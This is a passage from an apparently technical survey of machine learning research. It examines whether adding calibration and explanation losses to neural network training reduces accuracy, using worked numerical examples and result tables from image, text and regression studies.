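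The evidence on uncertainty losses is more direct, but it also comes from small networks. *Learn-by-Calibrating* (Thiagarajan, Venkatesh and Rajan, 2019) alternated between training two networks, one to predict a number and the other to predict the width of an interval around it. The second network learned to make its 90% intervals contain 90% of the true values, and likewise for other percentages. The first was then penalized whenever a true value lay outside the interval or too close to its edge. On all eight datasets, this method had lower prediction and calibration errors than four other methods that estimate uncertainty. The comparison did not include a plain network trained only for accuracy, so it cannot show that a calibration loss improves on ordinary training.

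Thiagarajan, Sattigeri and colleagues (2020) argue in *Calibrating Healthcare AI* that calibration can make a model both more reliable and easier to explain. They applied a similar method to 10,015 images of skin lesions with seven possible diagnoses, after another network had compressed each image into ten numbers. The method reached an accuracy of 73.9%, compared with 67.7% for a network trained with cross-entropy. However, it also replaced cross-entropy with a different task loss, so calibration may not be the reason for the gain.

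To explain a diagnosis, the team searched for a similar image that the model would classify with more confidence, and compared the two. The search used the predicted intervals as well as the class scores. Some comparisons helped people see that the model was responding to irrelevant corners of the images, a shortcut that training for calibration had not stopped it from learning. The method had no explanation loss, so it provides no evidence that such a loss improves accuracy or calibration.

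Seuss (2021), in *Bridging the Gap Between Explainable AI and Uncertainty Quantification to Enhance Trustability*, calls explanation and uncertainty "two sides of the same coin", because one shows how a model reached a decision and the other how reliable the decision is. For example, a program might label a face "sad" with only 30% confidence and add that something is covering the mouth. This is a good reason to give users both, but it does not show that training a network for one improves the other.

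Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that interpretable models need not be less accurate than black boxes (models too complicated for people to follow). The claim mainly concerns structured data with meaningful features, such as a person's age and number of past offences, where simple and complex methods often perform about equally well. US courts use COMPAS, a commercial program that needs more than 130 inputs, to predict reoffending. Rudin reports that a model with three rules about age and past offences is just as accurate.

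Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Because the team could understand the models, it found and corrected problems in the data, which improved the predictions significantly. This gain did not come from a regularising effect during training. Rudin wants models with an understandable structure, so these examples are only weak evidence for adding an explanation loss to a transformer.

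### The case for competition

People who expect the goals to compete can point to a short proof. Let θ₀ be the weights with the lowest possible task loss on the training data, and let θ₁ be the weights that minimise L_task + a · L_unc + b · L_exp. Then

L_task(θ₀) ≤ L_task(θ₁)

because θ₀ has the lowest task loss of all possible weights, and θ₁ is one of the possibilities. The two sides are equal only if θ₁ also minimises the task loss.

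Raising a multiplier cannot help either. Take a single penalty P, let θ minimise L_task + a · P, and let θ′ minimise L_task + a′ · P with a larger multiplier a′. Each is the best choice for its own multiplier:

L_task(θ) + a · P(θ) ≤ L_task(θ′) + a · P(θ′)

L_task(θ′) + a′ · P(θ′) ≤ L_task(θ) + a′ · P(θ)

Adding the two lines and cancelling gives (a′ − a) · (P(θ′) − P(θ)) ≤ 0, so the penalty is no higher at θ′. The first line then implies the task loss is no lower there.

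The proof is correct, but it applies only to training loss. A network may reach a very low training loss partly through shortcuts that fail on new cases. In another experiment, Ross and colleagues combined tumour measurements with iris flower measurements that revealed the diagnosis. They then penalised the features that the first network had used most. Training accuracy fell, but accuracy on test data without the flower measurements rose.

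A network can also have lower cross-entropy but be less accurate. Suppose two networks classify the same two examples, each with two possible classes. The first gives the correct class a probability of 51% on both examples, so it gets both right, with an average loss of 0.67. The second gives the correct class 99% on one example and 40% on the other, so it gets only one right, but its average loss is 0.46. In addition, the proof assumes that training finds the exact minimum, which gradient descent on a large network may not do.

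Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, analysed test error instead. They treat a demand for interpretability as a restriction: training has to choose from a smaller set of models that people consider interpretable. This could be the set of networks whose highlighted regions look sensible to a group of annotators. The error on new data then has two parts:

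test error = lowest error possible within the set + extra error from choosing with limited data

Restricting the set to interpretable models can raise the error of the best model in the set but never lower it. It can lower the extra error that comes from choosing a model using limited data, because a smaller set contains fewer models that fit the training data by luck. Suppose the best model overall has an error of 5% and the best interpretable one 7%. With few scans, the extra error might be 7 points for the full set and 2 for the restricted set, so the restriction would lower the total error from 12% to 9%. With many scans, the extra error might be 1 point and 0.5 points, so the restriction would raise the total from 6% to 7.5%.

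For two-class problems, the extra error is at most of order √(d/n), where n is the number of training examples and d measures how flexible the set of models is. With a hundred times more data, this limit is a tenth as large, and any advantage of the restricted set shrinks too. The advantage can disappear earlier if the full set contains a nearly perfect model, because its extra error can then fall as fast as d/n. Ignoring constant factors, that is 0.01 with 100,000 examples and d = 1,000, compared with √(100/100,000), or about 0.03, for a restricted set with d = 100 but no nearly perfect model. An explanation loss is therefore most likely to improve accuracy when data are scarce.

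A penalty has much the same effect as a restriction, because the weights that minimise the total loss also have the lowest task loss among all weights with an equal or smaller penalty. However, Dziugaite and colleagues assume that the set of interpretable models does not depend on the training data. A penalty computed on training images breaks this assumption, so their results apply to joint training only as an analogy. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), a paper on trade-offs in machine learning, argues that interpretability requires a loss of accuracy only when none of the accurate models is interpretable.

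Dziugaite and colleagues also describe how an accurate, interpretable model can exist but be computationally impractical to find. For example, a rule might have three lists of conditions and classify a case as positive if it meets every condition on at least one list. People can read such a rule easily. But unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false, no efficient algorithm can reliably find an accurate rule of this form, even when one exists. A computer can efficiently learn an accurate substitute in the form of a long list of short conditions, but that list is much harder to read.

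Limited capacity is another reason to expect the goals to compete. Suppose the shared layers of the ultrasound network could pass only one number to the output heads. If the label depended on the lesion's shape and the uncertainty depended on the scan's sharpness, that number would have to convey both, and at least one output would usually get worse. A second number would remove the problem, much as extra capacity did for Ruchte and Grabocka's pairs of digits.

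*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) is a review that contains the broadest collection of reported harms. It covers fairness, privacy, robustness to altered inputs, explainability and uncertainty. For each of the ten pairs of goals, Cresswell finds that pursuing either goal can harm the other. Cresswell mostly considers one standard method per goal, and argues that such harms must therefore be common. But the review deliberately looks only for negative interactions, and Cresswell acknowledges that positive ones exist, so it cannot show which kind is more common.

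One of Cresswell's examples concerning explanation and uncertainty is LIME, a method that randomly alters an input many times and fits a simple model to the resulting outputs. Its ranking of important features can change considerably with the random alterations, but users often see no sign of this. LIME also explains the predicted label without accounting for the model's uncertainty, so a clear explanation can make a doubtful prediction look reliable.

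In the other direction, Cresswell considers conformal prediction, which outputs a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Explaining why a model produced the set "benign or malignant" is harder than explaining a single label. Both examples concern tools that people apply to a finished model, not two losses acting on shared weights, so they are evidence that users can be misled but not that joint training reduces accuracy.

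Cresswell still thinks developers should pursue several goals at once, and suggests multi-objective optimisation. When they add a method for one goal, they should use ablations to measure its effect on every other goal, not just on accuracy. For the three goals here, this means training four networks: one with the task loss alone, one that adds an uncertainty loss, one that adds an explanation loss, and one that adds both. Each is then scored for accuracy, calibration and explanation quality. The experiments by Ross and colleagues and by Thiagarajan and colleagues each leave out part of this comparison.

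### The case for separation

A developer can protect accuracy by finishing the classifier before working on the other goals. *Before the Clinic* (2025), a paper on design principles for healthcare AI, notes that some methods improve calibration without retraining. The best known is temperature scaling, which divides all the class scores by the same number. This leaves the predicted label unchanged, so it can neither lower nor raise accuracy. Correcting the output also cannot recover information about a scan that the network has already discarded.

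Explanations can come from a second model. In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer only to produce attributions for a finished model. They first ran several existing explanation methods on each input, removed near-duplicates and kept the explanations that scored well on ten measures of faithfulness. They then trained the explainer with two losses, one for imitating the selected explanations and one for making the total score of the parts deleted from an input correlate with the resulting change in the original model's output.

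On 12 tasks with images, text and tables, DeepFaith had the highest overall faithfulness of the methods compared, and the original models kept their accuracy because DeepFaith left them unchanged. This is good evidence that a separate explainer can do well on standard tests. But the team selected the training explanations with the same ten measures later used to compare methods, which probably favoured DeepFaith. The finished explainer also works without access to the original model, so if a developer retrained that model, the explainer would still produce explanations suited to the old version.

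Correlation with deletion tests also has limits. Suppose a film review contains the words "excellent" and "superb", and either one is enough for a confident positive label. Deleting one word leaves the confidence unchanged, while deleting both lowers it by 0.4. Across the four possibilities (delete neither, only the first, only the second, or both), no pair of scores for the two words can reach a correlation above 0.82, because separate scores can't show that each word can replace the other.

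Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, use a single network but try to keep the classification separate from the explanation. In many earlier designs, the classifier received only the words that another component had selected as the rationale, so it could miss important information. Here the classifier receives the whole text, and the network scores each token's relevance to each class in the same pass.

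The training program then creates two altered texts, one that keeps mainly the high-scoring tokens and one that keeps mainly the rest, and runs the network on both. The explanation loss is low if the network still predicts the correct label from the first text but not from the second. The program uses this loss to improve the relevance scores, without training the network to classify the altered texts.

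Brinner and Zarrieß measured classification with the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms. On 954 scientific abstracts, the network scored 0.777, compared with 0.776 for a standard classifier. On film reviews, the scores were 0.975 and 0.965. They attribute these small gains to variation between training runs. The earlier designs they tested scored between 0.618 and 0.753 on the abstracts and between 0.930 and 0.955 on the reviews. The new rationales also had the highest comprehensiveness on both datasets, although several methods had better sufficiency on the abstracts.

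Brinner and Zarrieß argue that accuracy should not drop, because the classifier trains on unaltered text. But their design does not guarantee this, since the explanation loss still changes weights that the classifier shares. The experiment is better seen as a case where joint training with an explanation loss did no visible harm to accuracy. It did require more computation, with an extra pass through the network and more passes through the data. Mondal and Jagtap describe a similar compromise for images, IA-ViT, in which a second component learns to imitate the classifier's output. The two are trained jointly, with a loss that aligns their attention.

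Rudin objects to separate explainers mainly because they may misdescribe the model. If an explainer agrees with a model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and users may not know which. Even complete agreement would not be enough, because two models can make the same predictions from different information. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the outputs of COMPAS, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age, criminal history and other factors correlated with race.

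Rudin goes further and argues that every separate explanation must be partly wrong, since a perfectly faithful explanation would be the model itself. This claim is too strong for heatmaps, because a heatmap can correctly show that a label depended on a certain area while leaving out how the network used that area. But the missing information can matter a great deal. In one of Rudin's examples, the heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same on a picture of a dog.

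Cresswell's examples are also evidence against pursuing the goals separately. LIME and conformal prediction are both applied after a model is trained, and each can work as intended while the combination misleads users. Separation protects the classifier's accuracy, but someone still has to check that the label, the confidence and the explanation make sense together.

### Questions that divide the three views

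One disagreement is whether uncertainty is a separate goal from accuracy. Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, so with unlimited data, a flexible enough network and perfect training, minimising it yields the true probability of each class. Such a network is perfectly calibrated, and it is as accurate as possible because it picks the most likely class. Accuracy and calibration can therefore conflict only when data, capacity or training fall short of this ideal.

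No such result exists for plausible explanations. If the tissue around a tumour helps to show whether it is malignant, a penalty on attributions outside the lesion discourages the network from using real evidence, which could lower accuracy even with unlimited data. Whether an explanation loss helps or harms depends partly on whether people mark the relevant region correctly.

Another open question is whether explanation training changes a network's behaviour. If a penalty changes only the heatmaps, it cannot remove a shortcut and is unlikely to reduce accuracy much. The digit experiment by Ross and colleagues showed a large change in behaviour, but in the clothing experiment by Dembinsky and colleagues, the heatmaps changed much more than the accuracy.

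Researchers also disagree about how calibration and explanation affect each other, and part of the apparent effect may come from how they are measured. Suppose deleting the highlighted words lowers a two-class model's confidence from 99% to 90%, for a comprehensiveness score of 0.09. Temperature scaling with a factor of 2 changes these confidences to 91% and 75%, which raises the score to 0.16 even though the network and the highlighted words have not changed. A fair test would have to separate this effect from a real change in what the network depends on.

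Three goals can conflict even when every pair of them is compatible. For example, a network with two weights, x and y, might be trained on the losses x², y² and (x + y − 1)². Any two of these can reach zero together, the first two at (0, 0), the first and third at (0, 1), and the second and third at (1, 0). But no choice of weights brings all three to zero. Their lowest possible sum is 1/3, at x = y = 1/3, where each loss equals 1/9. So even if three experiments showed that each pair of goals is compatible, one network might not be able to achieve the best result on all three.

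## Does training for better uncertainty cost accuracy?

The task loss already rewards calibration, so accuracy and calibration conflict only when data, capacity or training is less than ideal. An added uncertainty loss can help in those cases, but it can also reduce accuracy if it pushes the network away from the true probabilities or makes those probabilities harder to learn.

### Calibration, resolution and noise

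The Brier score shows how confidence can improve while every answer stays the same. Count each answer as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and take the squared difference from the network's confidence. (With two classes, this is half the score defined earlier.) If the answers fall into groups with equal confidence, their average score splits exactly into three parts:

Brier score = Σ_b (n_b / N) · (c_b − a_b)² − Σ_b (n_b / N) · (a_b − a)² + a(1 − a)

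Group b contains n_b of the N answers. Their confidence is c_b, the fraction that are right is a_b, and the overall accuracy is a. The sum containing c_b − a_b is the calibration error. It uses squared gaps, whereas the ECE uses absolute gaps. The sum containing a_b − a is the resolution, which is large when confident answers are right much more often than less confident ones. The remaining term, a(1 − a), is the noise, which is the score a calibrated network would get if it gave every answer the same confidence.

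Suppose a network gives 100 answers, all with 90% confidence, and 70 are right. Its Brier score is 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25. The calibration error is (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04, the resolution is zero and the noise is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Lowering every confidence to 70% leaves the same 70 answers right but removes the calibration error, so the score falls to 0.21. With two classes, the average cross-entropy also falls, from 0.76 to 0.61.

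The score could fall further if the network assigned lower confidence to the answers that were more likely to be wrong. If it assigned 90% confidence to 50 of the answers and 50% confidence to the rest, and was right that often in each group, the resolution would be 0.04 and the score would be 0.17, with accuracy still at 70%.

### Why networks become overconfident

Trained networks are often overconfident even though the loss rewards calibration, because it does so only on the training data. A large network can learn to label nearly every training case correctly, and for those cases the right confidence is close to 100%. If the network is right on only 70% of new cases, the same confidence is far too high.

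Ye, Ma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Mitigating Transformer Overconfidence via Lipschitz Regularization* how transformers become overconfident. Multiplying all the class scores by the same number greater than 1 leaves the top answer unchanged but raises its probability. With two classes whose scores differ by 2, the top class has a probability of 88%, and the cross-entropy loss is 0.13 if that class is correct. Doubling the scores raises the probability to 98% and lowers the loss to 0.02. Once a network gets its training cases right, it can keep reducing its loss by producing larger scores, which also makes its mistakes on new cases more confident. Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) note in *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* that more complex networks often have calibration problems despite their higher accuracy.

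Temperature scaling reverses this growth after training by dividing every class score by a temperature T. In the example with 100 answers, 90% confidence between two classes corresponds to a score gap of 2.20 and 70% confidence to a gap of 0.85, so T should be about 2.6. Developers usually choose the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on a separate validation set. Temperature scaling leaves accuracy unchanged, so an uncertainty loss that lowers accuracy is worth using only if it gives better confidence estimates than temperature scaling does.

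Krishnan and Tickoo (2020), in *Improving model calibration with accuracy versus uncertainty optimization*, point out that temperature scaling lowers the confidence of correct answers as well as wrong ones, and that good calibration on the validation set may not carry over to different data. A single temperature also cannot correct a network that is overconfident about one class and underconfident about another.

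More flexible corrections can change the answers. *h-calibration* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim of recalibration as improving probabilities without reducing classification performance, but not every method achieves this. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) notes that methods which adjust confidence using a second classifier, trained to predict whether an answer is right, often lose accuracy. Matrix scaling, which computes each new class score from all the old ones, can reduce accuracy and worsen calibration. In the *Socrates Loss* experiments, it reduced a network's accuracy on 101 kinds of food from 78% to 49% and raised its ECE from 0.07 to 0.35. With 101 classes, the matrix has over 10,000 entries, so it can easily overfit the validation set.

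Developers can also limit the growth of the scores by changing the network's design. Ordinary attention compares two tokens by multiplying their contents, so a small change in the input can cause a very large change in the output. Ye and colleagues used a rescaled distance between the tokens instead. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the ECE was 0.066 with ordinary attention and 0.018 with the new kind, at about 85% accuracy for both. They reported the best test ECE reached during training, so both figures are probably optimistic. Still, the gap suggests that the ordinary transformer was not on the Pareto front, since its calibration could improve a lot without a loss of accuracy.

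### Penalties with the wrong minimum

A penalty on calibration error alone creates a more serious problem, because a program that always outputs the base rate, such as the always-benign one, incurs no penalty. Such a penalty adds weight to the Brier score's calibration term but not to its resolution term.

Suppose 30 of 100 lesions are malignant. A network gives 30 scans a 100% chance of malignancy, and 24 of those lesions are malignant. It gives the other 70 scans a 0% chance, but 6 of those are malignant too. Its accuracy is 88%, its Brier score is 0.12 and its calibration error is 0.017. A program that ignores the scans and always outputs "30% malignant" has an accuracy of 70%, a Brier score of 0.21 and no calibration error. If the total loss is the Brier score plus m times the calibration error, this program has a lower loss than the network whenever m is above 5.25.

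However, the network would do better than both if it changed its outputs from 100% and 0% to 80% and 8.6%. It would keep its accuracy of 88%, have no calibration error and score 0.10, and its total loss would be the lowest of the three options for every value of m. The penalty reduces accuracy only if training reaches the base-rate solution instead of this one. Confidence rewards based only on calibration carry the same risk for language models.

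Krishnan and Tickoo designed a loss that does depend on telling right answers from wrong ones. It sorts the answers in each training batch into four groups: accurate and certain (AC), accurate and uncertain (AU), inaccurate and certain (IC), and inaccurate and uncertain (IU). An answer is uncertain if the entropy of its class probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are, is above a threshold set early in training. The loss is

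L = log(1 + (n_AU + n_IC) / (n_AC + n_IU))

If 60 answers are accurate and certain, 20 are inaccurate and uncertain, 10 are accurate but uncertain, and 10 are inaccurate but certain, the loss is log(1.25), or 0.22. Plain counts have no useful gradient, so the method replaces them with smooth sums. For example, an accurate and certain answer adds p · (1 − tanh u) to n_AC, where p is its confidence and u its entropy.

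Krishnan and Tickoo added this loss when training Bayesian image classifiers, which average their predictions over several random draws of the weights. They report that these classifiers, which were not transformers, were better calibrated on altered images than existing methods. They present the loss as a way to maintain or improve accuracy.

The loss is not a proper scoring rule, so it can also reward overconfidence. Suppose 100 scans look exactly alike, the network labels 70 of them correctly, and all its answers count as certain. With smooth sums, the loss is log(1 + 30(1 − p) / (70p)), where p is the network's confidence. The loss is 0.17 at the calibrated confidence of 70% and 0.05 at 90%, and it keeps falling as confidence approaches 100%. With two classes, cross-entropy plus twice this loss is 0.95 at 70% confidence but only 0.86 at 90%. The labels stay the same, so in this case the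 loss harms calibration but not accuracy.

### Uncertainty losses in image classifiers

Another popular method, focal loss, multiplies the cross-entropy by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability of the correct class. With γ = 2, a case with p = 0.9 counts a hundredth as much as it would under plain cross-entropy, so becoming more confident about easy cases reduces the loss very little. Focal loss isn't a proper scoring rule either. For a two-class case with a true probability of 90%, its expected value is lowest at a forecast of about 70%. It can improve calibration because this pull towards underconfidence offsets the overconfidence caused by overfitting, but the two may not cancel exactly.

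The loss proposed in *Socrates Loss* adds an extra class for "unknown":

L = −(1 − p_y)^γ · [t · log p_y + β · (1 − t) · log p_unknown]

Here p_y is the probability of the correct class. The target t starts at 1 and then moves gradually towards the network's own past values of p_y. The penalty β is the highest probability given to any wrong class minus the probability of "unknown", or zero if this difference is negative. Suppose the correct class gets 50%, one wrong class 30%, "unknown" 10% and the remaining classes 10% in total. Then β is 0.2, and the network can lower its loss by moving probability from the wrong class to "unknown".

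The team ran seven tests and averaged each over five training runs. Two used vision transformers and the rest used convolutional networks. The table compares the new loss with cross-entropy. Temperature scaling doesn't change the accuracy of cross-entropy, so the table gives only the ECE for temperature scaling.

| Test | Network | Accuracy: cross-entropy | Accuracy: Socrates | ECE: cross-entropy | ECE: cross-entropy + temperature | ECE: Socrates |
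|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes of photographs) | Convolutional | 88.5% | 88.4% | 0.091 | 0.047 | 0.044 |
| House numbers | Convolutional | 97.2% | 97.3% | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| Food | Convolutional | 78.3% | 77.7% | 0.073 | 0.023 | 0.008 |
| CIFAR-100 | Convolutional (16 layers) | 72.1% | 71.3% | 0.132 | 0.030 | 0.035 |
| CIFAR-100 | Convolutional (110 layers) | 77.8% | 77.4% | 0.102 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
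| CIFAR-100 | Transformer, new | 49.0% | 49.1% | 0.164 | 0.018 | 0.041 |
| CIFAR-100 | Transformer, pretrained | 71.0% | 91.8% | 0.015 | 0.076 | 0.053 |

In the first six tests, the new loss changed accuracy by at most 0.8 percentage points and usually improved calibration greatly. But temperature scaling did about as well or better in five of the seven tests. The new loss gave clearly better calibration on the food pictures, where it lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. The team also tuned the new loss for each test but mostly used published settings for the competing methods.

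The pretrained transformer's results call for more caution, because its accuracy with cross-entropy had a standard deviation of 19 points across the five runs, so at least some runs probably failed. The 21-point advantage of the new loss may therefore reflect unstable training more than calibration. Another method, which first trains normally and then adds a second loss, reached 92.5% accuracy with an ECE of 0.006, better than the new loss on both scores. After temperature scaling, the reported accuracy rose from 71.0% to 74.5%. Temperature scaling cannot cause such a change, so something else must have differed between the two measurements.

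The same experiments show that even a proper scoring rule can be hard to train on. On CIFAR-100, the 16-layer network reached only 53.9% accuracy when trained on the Brier score, compared with 72.1% with cross-entropy. On the food pictures, the two losses gave almost equal accuracy. Although both losses have the same ideal solution, the Brier score's weak gradient early in training may explain its poor result on CIFAR-100. With 100 classes, the network starts by giving the correct class a probability of about 1%. The gradient with respect to that class's logit is then −0.99 for cross-entropy but only about −0.02 for the Brier score.

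In *Towards Calibrated Multi-label Deep Neural Networks*, Cheng and Vasconcelos (2024) trained models on images with several labels each, using a new strictly proper scoring rule as the loss and a regulariser on pairs of labels. This significantly reduced calibration error while keeping accuracy at the level of the best existing methods.

Developers can also combine several calibration methods. Neo and Chen (2025), in *Multi-Objective Optimization for Deep Neural Network Calibration*, studied seven, including ones that penalise overconfident outputs, train on blends of two images, or choose a separate temperature for each image. On CIFAR-10, their weighted combination was both more accurate and better calibrated than the best-calibrated single method in the comparison, with 93.9% accuracy and an ECE of 0.006, compared with 93.4% and 0.008.

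On CIFAR-100, the combination's ECE was 0.006 lower than that of the best-calibrated single method (0.039 against 0.045), but its accuracy was 1.8 points lower (73.5% against 75.3%). These figures compare the combination with its parts, not with cross-entropy alone, so they do not measure the total accuracy lost by training for calibration.

Neo and Chen also tested a vision transformer, SwinV2, on corrupted versions of the CIFAR-10 images. With equal multipliers on the losses, its accuracy was 82.7% and its ECE was 0.098. Their method of choosing multipliers lowered the ECE to 0.061 but also lowered accuracy to 81.0%. An existing method improved on equal multipliers in both measures, with an accuracy of 83.1% and an ECE of 0.085. So some of the calibration error could be removed without losing accuracy, but the largest reduction came with lower accuracy. In the same test, Neo and Chen's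 method slightly improved both measures for a convolutional network, raising accuracy from 76.8% to 77.3% and lowering ECE from 0.063 to 0.062.

### Learned variances in regression

Networks that predict a quantity, such as the distance to an object, can learn their uncertainty by outputting a mean μ and a variance s² for each input. If y is the true value, the Gaussian likelihood loss is

L = ½ · [(y − μ)² / s² + log s²]

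The variance s² here differs from input to input, whereas Kendall and colleagues' method for setting multipliers uses a single noise level per task. The gradient with respect to the mean is (μ − y)/s². If the prediction is too high by 2, the gradient is 2 when the variance is 1, the same as for half the squared error, and 0.5 when the variance is 4.

This can leave hard cases unlearned. For a single case, the loss is lowest when the variance equals the squared error. The gradient on the mean is then 1/(μ − y), which shrinks as the error grows, from 2 for an error of 0.5 to 0.1 for an error of 10. The network can reduce its loss on a hard case by raising the variance, and the prediction then improves very slowly.

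This weighting helps when large errors come from noisy measurements, which should have less influence, but it hurts when the network hasn't learned those cases yet. With unlimited data and perfect training, the true mean and variance still give the lowest expected loss, so the harm comes from how the network is trained and not from a real trade-off between accuracy and uncertainty.

Oh and Shin (2022), in *Improving Evidential Deep Learning via Multi-Task Learning*, studied a related problem in evidential regression, where the network outputs a prediction γ and three values, ν, α and β, that determine its uncertainty. The variance due to noise is β/(α − 1), and the variance due to lack of knowledge is β/(ν(α − 1)). The values ν and α act like counts of imaginary observations, so low values mean high uncertainty. Oh and Shin proved that as ν approaches zero, the gradient on the prediction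 also approaches zero, even if the prediction is wrong.

Adding a squared-error loss restores this gradient, but its gradients can conflict with those of the evidential loss. Oh and Shin showed that the two losses always push the prediction itself in the same direction. Any conflict must therefore come from the evidential loss's gradients on the uncertainty outputs, which share weights with the prediction. They argue that the conflict is strongest when the squared error exceeds a certain threshold, above which the evidential loss pushes the uncertainty up.

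Oh and Shin changed the squared-error loss instead of using gradient surgery to adjust the opposing gradients. When the squared error exceeds a threshold U, their loss becomes 2√U · |y − γ| − U, which grows linearly with the error. With U = 1, an error of 3 gives a gradient of size 2, compared with 6 under squared error. They tested this loss with convolutional networks that predict how strongly a drug binds to a protein. For regression, expected calibration error (ECE) compares many confidence levels with the share of true values that fall within the prediction intervals at each level.

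| Dataset | Evidential loss: squared error / ECE | With modified squared error | With plain squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davis | 0.275 / 0.184 | 0.273 / 0.156 | 0.266 / 0.179 |
| Kiba | 0.190 / 0.077 | 0.181 / 0.066 | 0.176 / 0.081 |
| BindingDB | 0.704 / 0.018 | 0.694 / 0.015 | 0.637 / 0.027 |

The modified loss improved both scores on all three datasets, although its advantage on Davis was small compared with the variation between runs. The plain squared error gave the most accurate predictions of the three versions but had worse calibration on Kiba and BindingDB than the evidential loss alone. This looks like a trade-off between the two added losses, but Oh and Shin did not report a full search over multipliers, which might have found a network better than either.

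Adding an uncertainty loss to the ordinary loss may have little effect on accuracy. *LCRA predicts event-aligned canopy responses across unseen Qinling landscapes* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that predicts how the greenness of mountain vegetation in China changes after hot, dry weather. The network was trained mainly on squared error, with a multiplier of only 0.02 on the Gaussian likelihood loss. On 2,973 test cases from areas it had not seen, its R² was 0.8127 with the likelihood loss and 0.8136 without it. The complete network's R² varied between 0.8084 and 0.8127 across three training runs, so a difference of 0.0009 from one run is negligible.

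The likelihood loss trained the network to estimate a variance for each prediction, but the variances were too large. Intervals meant to contain 95% of the true values contained 99.4%. Shen and colleagues then used validation data to rescale the variances, which made the intervals 38.6% narrower and lowered their coverage to 92.9%. Rescaling did not change the predictions themselves. In this case, training with the likelihood loss barely reduced accuracy, but the variances needed correction afterward.

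Their network was mainly recurrent, processing the observations one after another, with an attention step that compared neighbouring sites. The team also added the likelihood loss and a loss on differences between sites to the transformer iTransformer. Its R² rose by 0.0099 in a single run. But iTransformer's results had a standard deviation of 0.0181 across runs, and either added loss could have caused the change, so this is very weak evidence that training for uncertainty improves accuracy.

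### Transformers that label and measure a scene

Landgraf, Hillemann and colleagues ran a larger test with transformers in *A Comparative Study on Multi-task Uncertainty Quantification in Semantic Segmentation*. They trained one network to label every pixel of an image, another to estimate the distance at every pixel, and a third to do both. The labelling task used cross-entropy, and the distance task used the Gaussian likelihood loss. The joint network had a shared encoder and a separate decoder for each task, and each loss had a weight of 1.

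On Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, joint training lowered the labelling score from 0.772 to 0.738 and slightly raised the error in distance, from 7.45 to 7.54. The labelling score measures the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over classes. But the ECE of the labels improved from 0.033 to 0.028, and the share of wrong pixels marked as uncertain rose from 40% to 59%. On a smaller collection of indoor scenes, the labelling score fell from 0.470 to 0.466, while the ECE improved from 0.159 to 0.151.

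These results may not show a trade-off between accuracy and calibration, because the experiment added a second task rather than adding an uncertainty loss to an existing one. The second task may have reduced labelling accuracy by competing for the network's capacity. The team also did not search for better multipliers, and Kirchdorfer and colleagues found that the best ones for the same two tasks on Cityscapes were very unequal. The lower accuracy could therefore be due to a poor training setup, and the better calibration could be a side effect of the second task.

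Landgraf and colleagues also tried two ways of improving uncertainty estimates by averaging several predictions. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network repeatedly, each time switching off a random part of it. On the indoor scenes, ten runs with 20% switched off reduced the ECE of the separate labelling network from 0.159 to 0.102, but its labelling score fell from 0.470 to 0.422. A deep ensemble, which averages ten separately trained networks, reduced the ECE to 0.125 and raised the labelling score to 0.486. Both methods improved calibration on the same task and data, but only dropout reduced accuracy. The ensemble's main drawback was that it took about 40 times as long as a single network to process an image.

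## Does training on explanations change the model or only its explanations?

An explanation loss can fall because the network has come to depend on different parts of the input, or only because its heatmap has changed. To see how the heatmap can change alone, suppose the score for "malignant" includes a term for a coloured marker in the corner of the scan, where p is 1 if the marker is there and 0 if it is not. If the term is 5p, the input gradient at the marker is 5. If the term is 5(3p² − 2p³), the gradient is 30p(1 − p), which is zero at both p = 0 and p = 1. The marker adds 5 to the score in both cases, so the two networks give every scan the same label. A penalty on gradients outside the lesion would favour the network with the curved term, whose heatmap leaves out the marker even though the label still depends on it.

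### Losses on heatmaps and losses on edited inputs

Most explanation losses for images need a mask, which marks the pixels that people consider relevant. Let e_i be 1 for pixels inside the mask and 0 for the rest, and let ξ_i be pixel i's share of the total attribution, so that the shares sum to one. Two common losses act on the heatmap:

outside penalty = Σ_i ξ_i · (1 − e_i)

alignment loss = 1 − cos(ξ, e)

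Here cos is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers. Suppose a picture has four patches and the mask covers two of them. If all the attribution falls on one masked patch, the outside penalty is 0 but the alignment loss is 0.29. Both are 0 only if the attribution is split equally between the two masked patches. The alignment loss therefore discourages a network from relying on one part of a lesion, even if that part is enough for a correct diagnosis.

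Two other losses use the mask to edit the picture:

object-only loss = −log p(correct class), with everything outside the mask blanked out

object-removed loss = log C + Σ_c p_c · log p_c, with the object covered

C is the number of classes. With ten classes, the object-removed loss is 2.30 for a completely confident answer and 0 if every class gets 10%. Both of these losses require the same human knowledge as the heatmap losses, but they use it to make new training pictures and don't involve a heatmap.

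For text, Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022), in *UNIREX*, turned the comprehensiveness and sufficiency tests into losses. Let ℓ be the cross-entropy for the correct label, x the whole text and r the highlighted words:

L_comp = max(−m, ℓ(x) − ℓ(x without r)) + m

L_suff = max(−m, ℓ(r) − ℓ(x)) + m

With a margin m of 1, a classifier with a cross-entropy of 0.2 on the whole text and 0.7 without the highlighted words has an L_comp of 0.5. The loss reaches zero if the cross-entropy without those words rises to 1.2. Without the margin, training could keep lowering the loss by making the classifier ever worse on the shortened text. The team averages both losses over highlights covering 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of the words. A third loss trains the highlights to match words that people marked.

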